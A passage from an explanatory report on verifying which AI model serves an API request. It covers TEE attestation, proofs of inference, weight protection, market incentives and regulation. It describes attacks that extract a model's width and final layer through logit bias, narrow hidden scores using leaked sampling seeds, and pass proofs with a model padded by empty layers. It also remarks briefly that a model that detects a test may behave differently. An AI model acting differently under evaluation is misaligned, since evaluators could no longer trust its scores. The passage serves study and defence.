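The result $\ell$ is a list of perhaps 100,000 scores, but it depends on only $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width, a few thousand. Once an attacker has collected more than $d$ such lists, every new list is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can find $d$ by seeing when this starts. The attacker can also recover $W$ from these lists, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

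The APIs returned log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token's score, which let the researchers push each token into the list in turn. For under $20, they extracted the whole matrix from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and OpenAI stopped applying the bias to the log-probabilities it returned.

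The attack did not reach the deeper layers, so it was far from a full theft. It still gives providers a good reason not to return detailed log-probabilities to every customer just so auditors can compare them.

Random seeds carry a similar risk. Token-DiFR, the recomputation method described earlier, needs the seed that the server used to choose tokens. Anyone who knows the seed can work out the noise $g_i$ that the server added to each token's score at temperature $T$. If the server chose token $t$, then for every other token $i$

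$$\ell_t + Tg_t \ge \ell_i + Tg_i.$$

Anyone who knows the sampling seed can use each token of an answer to narrow down the model's hidden scores, as Song warns in discussing leaked sampling keys. A cautious provider would therefore give seeds to an auditor but not to the public.

### Recomputation in a sealed room

Recomputation always needs the weights, but the auditor doesn't need to receive a copy of them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system for parties that don't trust each other. Taps on the network record what the provider's hardware did. The provider keeps the records and gives the verifier only signed hashes of them. Later, the verifier picks a random sample, and the provider has to enter the matching records into a secure evaluation environment. The verifier gets a report in a format both sides agreed on in advance.

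Further measures guard against leaks, such as disconnecting the environment from outside networks and wiping its memory. The two sides can also repeat the computation on several kinds of trusted machine. A law firm could then rely on the auditor's report without anyone outside the provider keeping a copy of the weights. But the provider would have to install and maintain this equipment, and the firm would have to trust whoever supervised it.

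The table compares the methods.

| Evidence | What the recipient could learn about the model |
|---|---|
| Salted commitment | Only when the provider changes it |
| Attestation | A fingerprint of the code, but no weights |
| FlashProve | The architecture, plus up to one bit if a proof is missing |
| FlashProve-Next, from Song | Rough dimensions of a dense model, plus up to one bit if the software exceeds its error bounds |
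| Sable, from Solberg | Some intermediate values, which gradually reveal the weights |
| Spot checks from Anchuri and colleagues | Some of the weights, with each proof |
| Detailed log-probabilities | The width and part of the last layer |
| Recomputation | Everything, unless it takes place in a sealed environment |

### A fingerprint of code that nobody can read

The law firm might learn from an attestation report that a server is running software with a certain fingerprint. To learn what that software does, somebody has to read its source code and confirm that this source compiles to a program with the same fingerprint. The usual way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets the same program, bit for bit.

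Apple and Meta publish some of their code, but according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, neither had fully reproducible builds for its confidential service when the essay appeared. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's service and rated this a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction could add a backdoor. Meta has since made partial progress.

Smaller services have similar gaps. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, audited a live service and found that its gateway assembled its code at startup instead of running a fixed program that the hardware had measured. Someone could have installed a key giving them full administrative access without the attestation showing it. The hardware also did not measure the model's weights or the software that ran it. Bednar still thought the attestation provided substantial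 evidence, but for a narrower claim than "private inference" suggests.

On a rented cloud machine, the software that checks the hardware's signature may also be closed source. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* objects that customers of Microsoft's Azure Attestation rely on Microsoft's signature instead of a hardware claim they can verify themselves.

Providers could in principle publish their code without revealing the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends putting a generic loader in the TEE. The loader receives the encrypted weights and architecture, decrypts them and runs the model. It contains no secrets, partly because anyone with the program could extract them by reverse engineering. One loader could serve many models and might rarely need to change.

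That design fits a simple server better than a highly tuned one. A large provider's stack may include custom GPU kernels, scheduling rules and a speculative decoding method, which competitors could copy from the source code to lower their own costs. A kernel written for an unusual architecture would also reveal something about the model. The provider could encrypt these parts along with the weights, but then reviewers could not tell what they do. Hosts that run unmodified vLLM or SGLang risk much less, since both programs are already public.

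### Who gets to read the code

Publishing the whole stack, as Cohere plans to do, gives customers the strongest assurance. Any researcher can look for hidden prompts, quantization in memory or ways to swap the weights, and rebuild the program to check its fingerprint. But competitors can also read the code, and attackers can search it for flaws.

In a confidential review, the provider shows its source code only to an auditor, who builds the program and signs a statement about its fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar arrangement called shared source, in which the model's owner and the cloud company can inspect the code but the customer cannot. The auditor should do the build or at least repeat it, because a provider that controlled the only build could add something that wasn't in the source. If the build is not reproducible, the auditor has to use analysis tools to compare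 the program with the source.

The law firm would then trust the auditor instead of the provider, much as it trusts a company's audited accounts. But a provider that updates its stack every week would have to employ an auditor continuously or let the evidence go out of date between reviews.

With partial disclosure, the provider publishes only a small guard program that checks the weights, decrypts requests and signs responses, and keeps the scheduler and kernels secret. This can work reasonably well for private inference, because the guard can cut the secret code off from the network and make it very hard for that code to leak customer data. But the secret code also computes the answer, so the guard could confirm that the right weights were loaded but not that the kernels used all of them at full precision. Partial disclosure therefore gives customers weaker protection against model substitution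 than against data leaks.

Cryptographic proofs avoid most of this problem, because the checker tests the result and not the program that produced it. A provider using them could keep its whole serving stack secret and publish only the rules of the proof.

### TEEs as protection for the weights

TEEs can also make weights harder to steal, which gives developers a reason to adopt them whether or not customers ask for evidence. A developer can encrypt its weights and release the key only to an attested TEE, so a thief who copied the disk could not use them. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE sends a temporary public key with its attestation report, and a key server encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key so that only this TEE can recover it.

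Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a scheme of this kind in June 2025. According to noze, the document describes itself as "just a sketch" of early research, so it does not show that Anthropic has deployed the system.

The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, the top two of which are meant to withstand attackers such as state-sponsored groups. For these levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available. RAND requires an auditor to examine the code in the TEE and confirm that it does not leak the weights. A developer that met this standard would already have done much of the work that verifiable serving requires. But RAND also requires protection against physical attacks, which current TEEs do not fully provide.

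Developers can also use the same technology when customers want a model on their own premises. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this purpose. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that a key broker sends the customer's machine a single-use challenge. The machine returns a measurement of the running software and attestation of its processor and, if required, its GPU. The broker releases the key only if everything matches conditions signed by the model's developer, and it can withdraw access later if those conditions change.

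OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip GPU verification, so passing them shows only that the protocol's logic works. The standard also provides no way to distinguish a valid signature from one made with a key an attacker has extracted from a chip.

OPAQUE's Imran Siddique sums up the aim as "WCM protects the model from the customer." Verifiable serving has the opposite aim, but both rely on the same chips and the same kind of report. Once a developer has installed these chips to prevent theft, also sending the reports to customers would take little effort. The main remaining burden would be letting outsiders review the code.

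Secrecy and verification can still conflict. The program in the TEE handles the decrypted weights, so a developer may worry that publishing its source would help thieves find a flaw. Even after the developer fixes a flaw, the old version remains dangerous because a thief could run it and request the key from the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing old versions' access to the key. But they also want every party to be able to audit the code, since each needs assurance that the code does not leak that party's secrets.

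### A valid proof for a hollow model

Even a perfect proof about secret weights shows only that a response came from the model the provider committed to. If the provider committed to a poor model at the start, every later proof would still pass. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider could exploit this to sell a small model as a large one.

The attack applies when the architecture is public and the weights are secret. The provider starts with a small model and announces an architecture with more layers. Each layer of a typical language model calculates a correction and adds it to its input:

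$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + F(x_{\text{in}}).$$

If the provider fills the extra layers with zeros, $F$ is always zero and each extra layer passes its input on unchanged, so the enlarged model gives the same answers as the small one. The provider commits to the enlarged model, runs only the small one when customers send requests, and computes the trivial layers later if someone asks for a proof. The proof is valid because the committed model would have produced that answer.

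A similar trick makes the model look wider. The provider stores several copies of each internal number and arranges the weights so that the copies never mix. The last layer averages the copies, which gives the original scores. Some older models mark word order with a fixed formula that depends on the model's width, which blocks this trick, but most current models mark word order in ways that don't block it.

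Gong and colleagues tested both tricks together on a model with 6 layers and a width of 512, which they declared as having 12 layers and a width of 1,024. Serving speed and text quality did not change. Proving took 4.8 times as long as when the small model was declared at its true size, almost the same as for a model that really was the larger size. But the larger model also took 2.4 times as long as the small one to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token.

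The attack saves much money only if proofs are rare. Suppose serving a request costs 1 unit with the large model and 1/3.1 of a unit with the hollow one, and a proof costs 72 units for either. If the provider proves one request in 1,000, switching to the hollow model cuts its average cost per request from 1.072 units to about 0.395, a saving of 63%. If it proves every request, the saving is less than 1%. These savings are only illustrative, because the threefold difference in serving cost comes from very small models.

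Attestation would make the attack less profitable. If the measured software runs all the declared layers, the provider pays for extra computation that does nothing useful. A reviewer would need to confirm that the software has no shortcut for layers full of zeros.

The conference reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers had much reason to serve a smaller model than advertised. Customers usually judge a model by its answers, not its number of parameters. They would probably notice if the model were much smaller than advertised, and a slightly smaller one would save the provider little. This is a fair reason to doubt that the attack would benefit providers, but it does not weaken the finding that a proof about secret weights does not establish their quality.

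Requiring the provider to prove that its weights aren't all zero would not be enough, because other weights can be equally useless. Song instead hides the architecture and asks customers to rely on the developer's official commitment. This removes the misleading claim about size, but the customer still needs a reason to believe that the committed model is any good.

### Testing the committed model

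An independent evaluator could supply that reason without seeing the weights:

1. The developer publishes a commitment that covers the weights and settings, in a public log so that it can't show different commitments to different people.
2. The evaluator sends its test questions and requires evidence that every answer came from the committed model.
3. The evaluator publishes the scores together with the commitment and signs the result.
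4. The law firm checks that the evidence attached to its own response names the same commitment.

The firm would then know that the model that read its contract was the one that earned those scores. A model padded with useless layers would score like a small one, so an evaluator wouldn't have to find those layers. The developer also couldn't send the test questions to a better model, as it can today, because the evidence would not match.

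This may be one of the few uses for which proofs are already affordable. At the costs estimated earlier, proving 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $3,000 in GPU time under FlashProve's strict test, or less than $10 under the looser one. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would still exclude tests with long documents or long reasoning. Attestation could cover those tests if the evaluator had reviewed the serving code.

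The evaluator's test result applies only to what the provider's commitment covers. If the commitment left out the reasoning budget, the provider could use a large budget during the test and a small one for customers. If it covered every setting, each edit to the system prompt would produce a new commitment with no test score. The evaluator could rerun a short test after small changes and the full test only when the weights change.

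The evaluator also has to keep its questions private, or the developer could train the model on them before committing. A model that detects a test may also behave differently than it does in ordinary use, even with the same weights. The firm would therefore learn from a match which model the evaluator tested, but not how well that model handled this particular contract.

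## Demand from customers and requirements in law

An evaluator can tie its test scores to the law firm's response only if the provider publishes a commitment and attaches evidence to its responses. A provider might do that because customers will pay for it or because a law requires it, but as of December 2026 neither reason is strong. Business customers mostly ask for assurance that their data will stay private, and none of the laws and bills discussed below would make a provider show which model served a request.

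### Customers ask for privacy

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed misuse monitoring for customers who don't want the company to keep their data. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) quoted executives at two software companies about the preview. Sunil Agrawal, who heads information security at Glean, said that enterprise adoption of AI "depends solely on customer control of data". Ashish Nagar, a co-founder of Level AI, wanted control over how providers use and store data and whether they train on it. OpenAI said its customers had asked for predictability about how it would protect their content. None of them mentioned confirming which model answers. This is a small sample, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere have all built products around the demand for control over data.

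Customers have clearer reasons to worry about a data leak than about a provider substituting a cheaper model. A law firm that uses an API to list the clauses in a client's contract has to tell the client if someone misuses the contract's details, and may have to answer to a regulator. If the provider runs a cheaper model instead, the list may be just as good, and if a clause is missing, the firm can't trace the omission to the substitution.

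Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for another to supply the information needed to demonstrate its compliance, and to allow audits. A purchasing department that already collects this evidence from its other suppliers will ask an AI provider for it too, but has no similar reason to ask the provider which model weights it runs.

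Intermediaries have started to enforce privacy promises as well. After the leaks of November 2026, OpenRouter said it would continually run the researchers' tests with planted secrets and check network paths for hosts that forward requests to third parties. It also requires new assurances before restoring an endpoint's zero-retention status. The path checks might expose a host that secretly resells another company's model, but OpenRouter announced no test of which model a host runs.

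Prices are weak evidence of how much customers value these features. Cohere charges nothing extra for its encrypted tier, and OpenAI has not published a price for Private Inference. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's enterprise data controls are also free, apart from the storage and traffic that customers buy from their own cloud companies. It expects such features to become a condition of winning business customers. If it is right, providers will install confidential computing without learning what customers would have paid for it, and without any pressure to add a check on the weights.

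### Who would want to know the model

Some customers have more reason than the law firm to care which model they get. A company that builds a medical product on an API tests the product with one model and needs to know if that model changes. Researchers who publish results about a named model need to have tested that model. Zhang and colleagues advise them to run at least three separate sessions on an endpoint and to be suspicious if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5%. Even if the endpoint passes, they should keep sending test questions daily or every few thousand requests, because resellers change what they serve. Evidence on each response would replace this work, but buying from the developer would also replace it for most purposes.

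There is little survey evidence on whether such buyers would pay for proof, but the documents they now accept suggest that few insist on it. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) lists the usual documents as the developer's model card, a contract clause about where data will stay, and a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant reviews a company's controls. An accountant could examine model identity under SOC 2's optional category for whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but the report would still describe the provider's controls rather than any particular response.

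Customers can also keep logs. Amazon's Bedrock service records the text of each request and answer once the customer turns logging on. noze points out that such logs show that a call took place but not which weights served it.

Cheap audits may further reduce demand for verifiable serving. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) presents a method of identifying models from single-token answers, designed for customers who can spend "cents, not dollars" on checking many endpoints. This may be enough for a customer whose main worry is a dishonest reseller.

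### What traffic figures suggest

The closest thing to evidence of what customers choose is traffic on OpenRouter, which handles about 25 trillion tokens a day. Phala, a host that relies on TEEs, received about 40 to 75 billion of these a day in the month up to November 11, according to Miller. That is 0.16 to 0.3% of the total. All the hosts that rely on TEEs together carry 0.5% or less.

Some of Phala's traffic may have come from customers who never chose it. A customer can name a model and leave the choice of host to OpenRouter. In a guide to its routing, OpenRouter describes a default that gives each host a weight based on its price $p$:

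$$w \propto \frac{1}{p^2}$$

Under this rule, a host that charges twice as much as a competitor gets a quarter as much traffic, and one that charges 10% less gets 23% more. A price cut by Phala would therefore have looked like growing demand for TEEs. OpenRouter's documentation page *provider routing* describes a different default, which also considers errors and whether a host returns well-formed tool calls, so better reliability could also have looked like growing demand.

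Model choice biases the figure in the other direction. A customer who needs Claude can't get attested responses from it, so Phala's figures leave that customer out even if they want attestation. If the models that TEE hosts offer made up a tenth of OpenRouter's traffic, for example, a 0.5% share of the total would be 5% of the traffic these hosts could compete for. Tokens are also a poor measure of value, because a coding agent left running overnight can use more of them than a law firm's most sensitive contracts do in a month.

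The figures are least reliable as a measure of demand for proof. Customers who reached Phala through OpenRouter could not check the hardware attestation themselves, so anyone who wanted to would have bought directly from Phala or Tinfoil. Miller reports that most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, so its direct sales were smaller than its sales there. Demand for TEE-based inference among OpenRouter's customers therefore looks small, and most of it was probably for privacy.

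### What investors are paying for

Investors expect more demand than customers have shown. Attestable, a startup working on zero-knowledge proofs of inference, raised about $20 million at a valuation of $71 million before it had a product, according to Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv*. It closed the round, led by TLV Partners and Altimeter Capital, in November 2025 and announced it in August 2026.

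In Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, Attestable's chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, says the company first aims to protect AI labs from attackers who want to steal their models, and to let the labs prove to a third party that they are secure. Selling proofs to API customers is not its main plan. Bar-On expects the technology to become part of regulation later, and of agreements between organisations that don't trust each other. The company has 15 employees and few expenses beyond salaries, so it can wait some time for that demand to appear.

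Lucid Computing, which raised $13 million in November 2026, sells hardware-backed evidence of where a model ran, which would help customers who must keep their data within a particular country. Nexithon Technologies describes the investment as a bet that regulators will require such evidence, and leaves open whether the buyers who need it will pay for it. Both companies have raised money on the expectation that governments and security teams will want evidence, so their funding is only weak evidence of demand from ordinary API customers.

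### Hidden quality and honest sellers

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a customer values a million tokens from a full model at $6 and a million from a quantized copy at $3. Honest hosts serve the full model, which costs them $5 per million tokens. Dishonest hosts sell the copy under the full model's name and spend $2. If half the hosts are honest and customers can't tell which, customers will pay no more than the average value, $4.50. Honest hosts would lose at least 50 cents on each sale, so they leave the market. Customers then realise that only the copy remains and pay at most $3. The full model is no longer sold, even though customers value it at $1 more than it costs to serve.

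*LLM eBay* (2026) applies this argument to the sale of fine-tuned models, where the seller knows how well the training went and the buyer has no cheap way to find out. Hosts face a similar pressure. Bruckner notes that quantized and smaller models cost much less to run, while the risk of detection has been low.

The market for API access has not collapsed, though. In the example, honest hosts can stay in the market if customers believe that at least two thirds of hosts are honest, because the average value is then at least $5. Customers seem to trust the large developers at least that much. They have some reason to, since these companies sell to the same customers for years and have reputations to protect. Akerlof's argument applies much better to anonymous resellers.

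Unlike a used-car dealer, a provider can also choose the quality again for every request. Economists call this moral hazard, and their usual remedy is to pay for results. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proposes tying a provider's payment to the quality of its answers, so that it loses money by serving a poor model. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the seller secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens it uses on a task. A contract that rewards success can make the more capable model the profitable choice.

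Customers with such a contract would have little need to know which model ran, but somebody would have to grade the answers. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* assumes in its main analysis that grading is free, and uses data from mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers. To grade a list of termination clauses, the law firm would have to pay a lawyer to read all forty pages, which is the work it wanted the model to do. Payment by results could therefore replace proof of which model ran for some customers, but not for those whose answers are expensive to check.

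### Why silence doesn't look bad

If hidden quality hurts honest sellers, they should want to reveal theirs. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, showed that this incentive can lead every seller except the worst to disclose. Suppose four providers serve the advertised model on 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of requests, and customers pay in proportion. If none of them discloses, customers assume the average, 85%. The best provider can gain 15 points by proving its figure. Customers then assume that the remaining three average 80%, so the second gains 10 points by following, and after that the third gains 5. The worst provider can stay silent, but customers can then infer that its figure is 70%.

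This unravelling depends on evidence being cheap. If producing it costs each provider the equivalent of 8 points, the best provider still gains by disclosing, with 92 instead of 85, and so does the second, with 82 instead of 80. The third would get 72 by disclosing but 75 by staying silent with the fourth, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops. Boyan Jovanovic analysed this effect in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982).

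Voluntary disclosure may never start if customers already trust every provider. With figures of 100%, 99%, 98% and 97%, the average is 98.5%. The best provider can gain only 1.5 points, so no provider spends 8 to disclose. Large developers are probably in a similar position. Most of their customers already trust the model name on a response, so the developers can't charge much for proving that it is accurate.

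Customers can't tell whether a closed-weight provider offers no evidence because it substitutes models, or because proofs need 70 times the GPU time of serving and attestation would open its code to outsiders. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a seller with bad news can stay silent without giving it away when buyers know that some sellers have no evidence to give. As attestation becomes cheaper and more common, the second explanation will become less convincing.

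Finally, customers will demand evidence of model identity only if they notice that it is missing. Most have never received it from any provider, so they don't fault a particular provider for not offering it. A large developer could change that by offering it first, and its competitors would then have to explain why they had not. But that developer would have to persuade customers that the evidence matters, and its competitors could copy the feature once customers were persuaded.

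### What the evidence would have to earn

A provider's choice also depends on how many customers share the cost. Let $k$ be the percentage by which verification raises serving costs, including what the provider loses by giving up the freedom to use cheaper configurations at busy hours. Let $c$ be serving costs as a share of revenue, and $v$ the share of revenue that comes from customers who value proof. To keep its profit, the provider needs extra revenue of

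$$c \times k.$$

If verification adds 8% to serving costs, and serving costs are half of revenue, verification costs 4% of revenue. These numbers are illustrative, although 8% is within the range measured for confidential mode.

Suppose a tenth of revenue comes from customers who value proof, and the others will not pay more than they do now. If the provider adds evidence to every response, the customers who value it have to cover the whole cost, and their prices rise by $ck/v$, or 40%. If it sells the evidence as a separate tier, only those customers' requests cost more to serve, and their prices rise by 4%.

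A separate tier also has fixed costs, such as code reviews, new software and sales staff who can explain an attestation report. The last column of the table assumes that these costs equal 1% of the provider's total revenue.

| Share of revenue from customers who value proof | Price rise if every response carries evidence | Price rise for a separate tier | Separate tier with fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
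| 1% | 400% | 4% | 104% |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 14% |
| 50% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| 100% | 4% | 4% | 5% |

A separate tier for verifiable serving looks like a product that some firms would buy if it accounts for a tenth of revenue, but not if it accounts for only 1%, unless a cloud company or chip maker has already paid most of the fixed costs.

How much a law firm would pay for proof of which model answered its requests depends on how often it suspects that the provider substitutes a worse one. If it thinks that 2% of its requests go to a model half as useful, proof makes the service worth about 1% more, which would not justify a 4% price rise. To justify that rise, the firm would have to suspect substitution on about 8% of requests. A firm that could lose a client over one bad answer might pay more than its expected loss, as people do for insurance.

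A paid tier for verified serving would also be awkward to sell, because charging extra to prove that the provider serves the real model would give its other customers reason to ask whether they are getting it. Moving the verified requests to a separate pool of servers would leave fewer requests to batch together, so the 8% could grow.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on what developers must disclose about the models they put on the market, but these rules don't cover which model answers each API request. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and a shorter set of information for companies that build on the model. The shorter set, listed in Annex XII, includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the release date. A developer could supply all of this accurately and still send some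 requests to a different model.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The mark has to show that AI produced the content, but it doesn't have to identify the model.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, give some customers a better argument. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically, and Article 25 requires its maker to agree in writing with suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. A maker that relied on an API would have good reason to ask for model commitments, because a substantial modification requires a new assessment of the system, and the maker can't assess a change it doesn't know about. But the Act leaves the details to the two companies. Both might be satisfied with a promise to give notice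 before changing the model, which would not be evidence about any particular response.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, comes closest to addressing verifiable serving. Its model documentation form includes an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity, where such evidence is available. For models that people download, the form's example is a secure hash, which is in effect a model commitment. For models sold as a service, the example is the address of the API endpoint, which identifies the server a customer contacts but not what runs behind it.

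The European Commission has stronger powers than customers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to evaluate a model through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. If it used only the API, it could not confirm that the model it tested is the one other people get, a problem Pogorelec describes for any outside evaluator.

### Contracts and misleading claims

It can be illegal for a provider to sell one model under another's name even without a law specific to AI, but proving it is hard.

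API contracts usually identify a model by the name in the provider's documentation. If the contract promises that the service will match the documentation, and the documentation ties a dated name to one version, the provider breaches the contract by serving another version under that name. The provider promises less when the name refers to whichever version it currently recommends. Software contracts also commonly disclaim other warranties and limit the damages a customer can recover. None of these terms requires the provider to supply evidence with each response that it came from the promised version.

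Small customers would gain little from a claim. If the law firm paid 10 cents for its request and the substitute cost a third as much, the overcharge was about 7 cents. A company that spends $10 million a year and receives the cheaper model on a tenth of its requests overpays by about $670,000 a year. It has a reason to demand evidence, and it spends enough that a provider might listen.

Under EU Directive 2019/770, if a consumer receives a digital service over a period of time and a fault appears during it, the trader must prove that the service conformed to the contract. This could apply to someone who subscribes to a chatbot for private use, but a law firm buying API access for its business is not a consumer. Directive 2006/114 on misleading advertising also protects businesses. Courts or authorities can order an advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim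 as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient.

Similarly, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they advertise them. A provider's internal deployment records would probably serve as that basis. In all these cases, a court or regulator has to ask for evidence, and the provider can answer with its own records, so the customer still has to trust the provider to have kept them honestly.

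### What US laws and bills would add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, release a report with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Under SB 53, the state can question what a developer claims about a model's risks, but the Act does not require evidence of which model answered a request.

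Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they let a company deploy it. That would eventually raise the question of whether the deployed model is the one that passed, since otherwise the test doesn't protect the public.

Three federal proposals described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) go further. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As Transformer describes them, none would require evidence of which model served a request. However,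 an evaluator inside the company could look at deployment records, and an approval rule would give the regulator a reason to ask for better evidence.

### A draft standard for signed answers

Even if a law required evidence, providers would need an agreed format for it. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a format for signed model names. The document is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and it expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

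Flores adapts the system that lets mail servers check where an email came from. The provider signs the text of each answer together with its own identity, the model's name and the time. A separate signed register lists the provider's public keys, the models it may serve and the addresses it may serve them from. A record under the provider's internet domain points to its entry in the register, so an attacker would have to compromise both the domain and the register to pass off a forged entry.

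Checking an answer involves several steps:

1. The customer's software looks up the provider it meant to contact, ignoring any provider named in the seal, since an impostor could name itself.
2. It confirms that the provider's entry is still valid. If the provider has declared that it seals every answer, the software rejects one without a seal. A reseller therefore can't hide a substitution by removing the signature.
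3. It checks the time, allowing by default a seal up to an hour old, and then verifies the signature.
4. It confirms that the register lists both the model and the address that answered.

The seal covers the text of the answer but not the customer's request. With the seal alone, the law firm could show that a provider attributed a list of clauses to a certain model, but not which contract the list was about. The signature Guan proposes in *AEX* also covers the request, so it would be more useful in a dispute.

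Like Guan's signature, the seal does not show that the named model did the computation. But if the name is false, the customer holds a signed statement that the provider can't disown. This would make a contract claim easier to bring if someone could show the name was false, for example with a leaked record or a statistical audit. The proposal also makes it harder to keep such evidence for years, because retiring a signing key invalidates every seal made with it. Flores therefore proposes retiring keys only when they are stolen, not when they are routinely replaced.

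A standard like this would be easy to adopt, but it relies on providers to declare that they will seal their answers, and the draft does not require them to do so.

### Demand from governments

The strongest future demand may come from governments. Razzaq lists four uses for proofs of inference from Anthropic's announcement. Two are for regulators, who could confirm that hardware is serving a model, in support of rules on the pace of AI development, and enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. The other two are detecting tampered servers and letting users verify where a text came from. Anthropic says such proofs could contribute to a "toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

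An international agreement might pause the training of new models but let data centres keep answering requests with existing ones. Each side would worry that the other was secretly training. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that because the technical tools for checking this aren't ready, a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centres could reopen.

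This would change the economics. A provider may reject an overhead of 8% if the only benefit is pleasing a few careful customers, but it would accept a much larger one if the alternative were an idle data centre. Inspectors could also check random samples and wait hours for a proof, so methods too slow for ordinary API traffic might be good enough.

A proof of inference shows that an answer came from a certain model, but the evidence would also have to show what else the chips were doing, which is harder. If a data centre can process 10 billion tokens an hour and its operator accounts for 7 billion, up to 30% of its capacity could have gone into training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, therefore pairs recomputation and proofs with measures to account for undeclared computation, and warns against staking most technical and political effort on verifying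 inference alone. Verifying instead that training stays within agreed limits would let some training continue, but is arguably more difficult. Researchers at *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computation a training run used.

None of this would automatically benefit API customers. An inspector only needs to know that every response came from a permitted model, so a provider could still switch the law firm to the cheapest permitted model without telling the firm.
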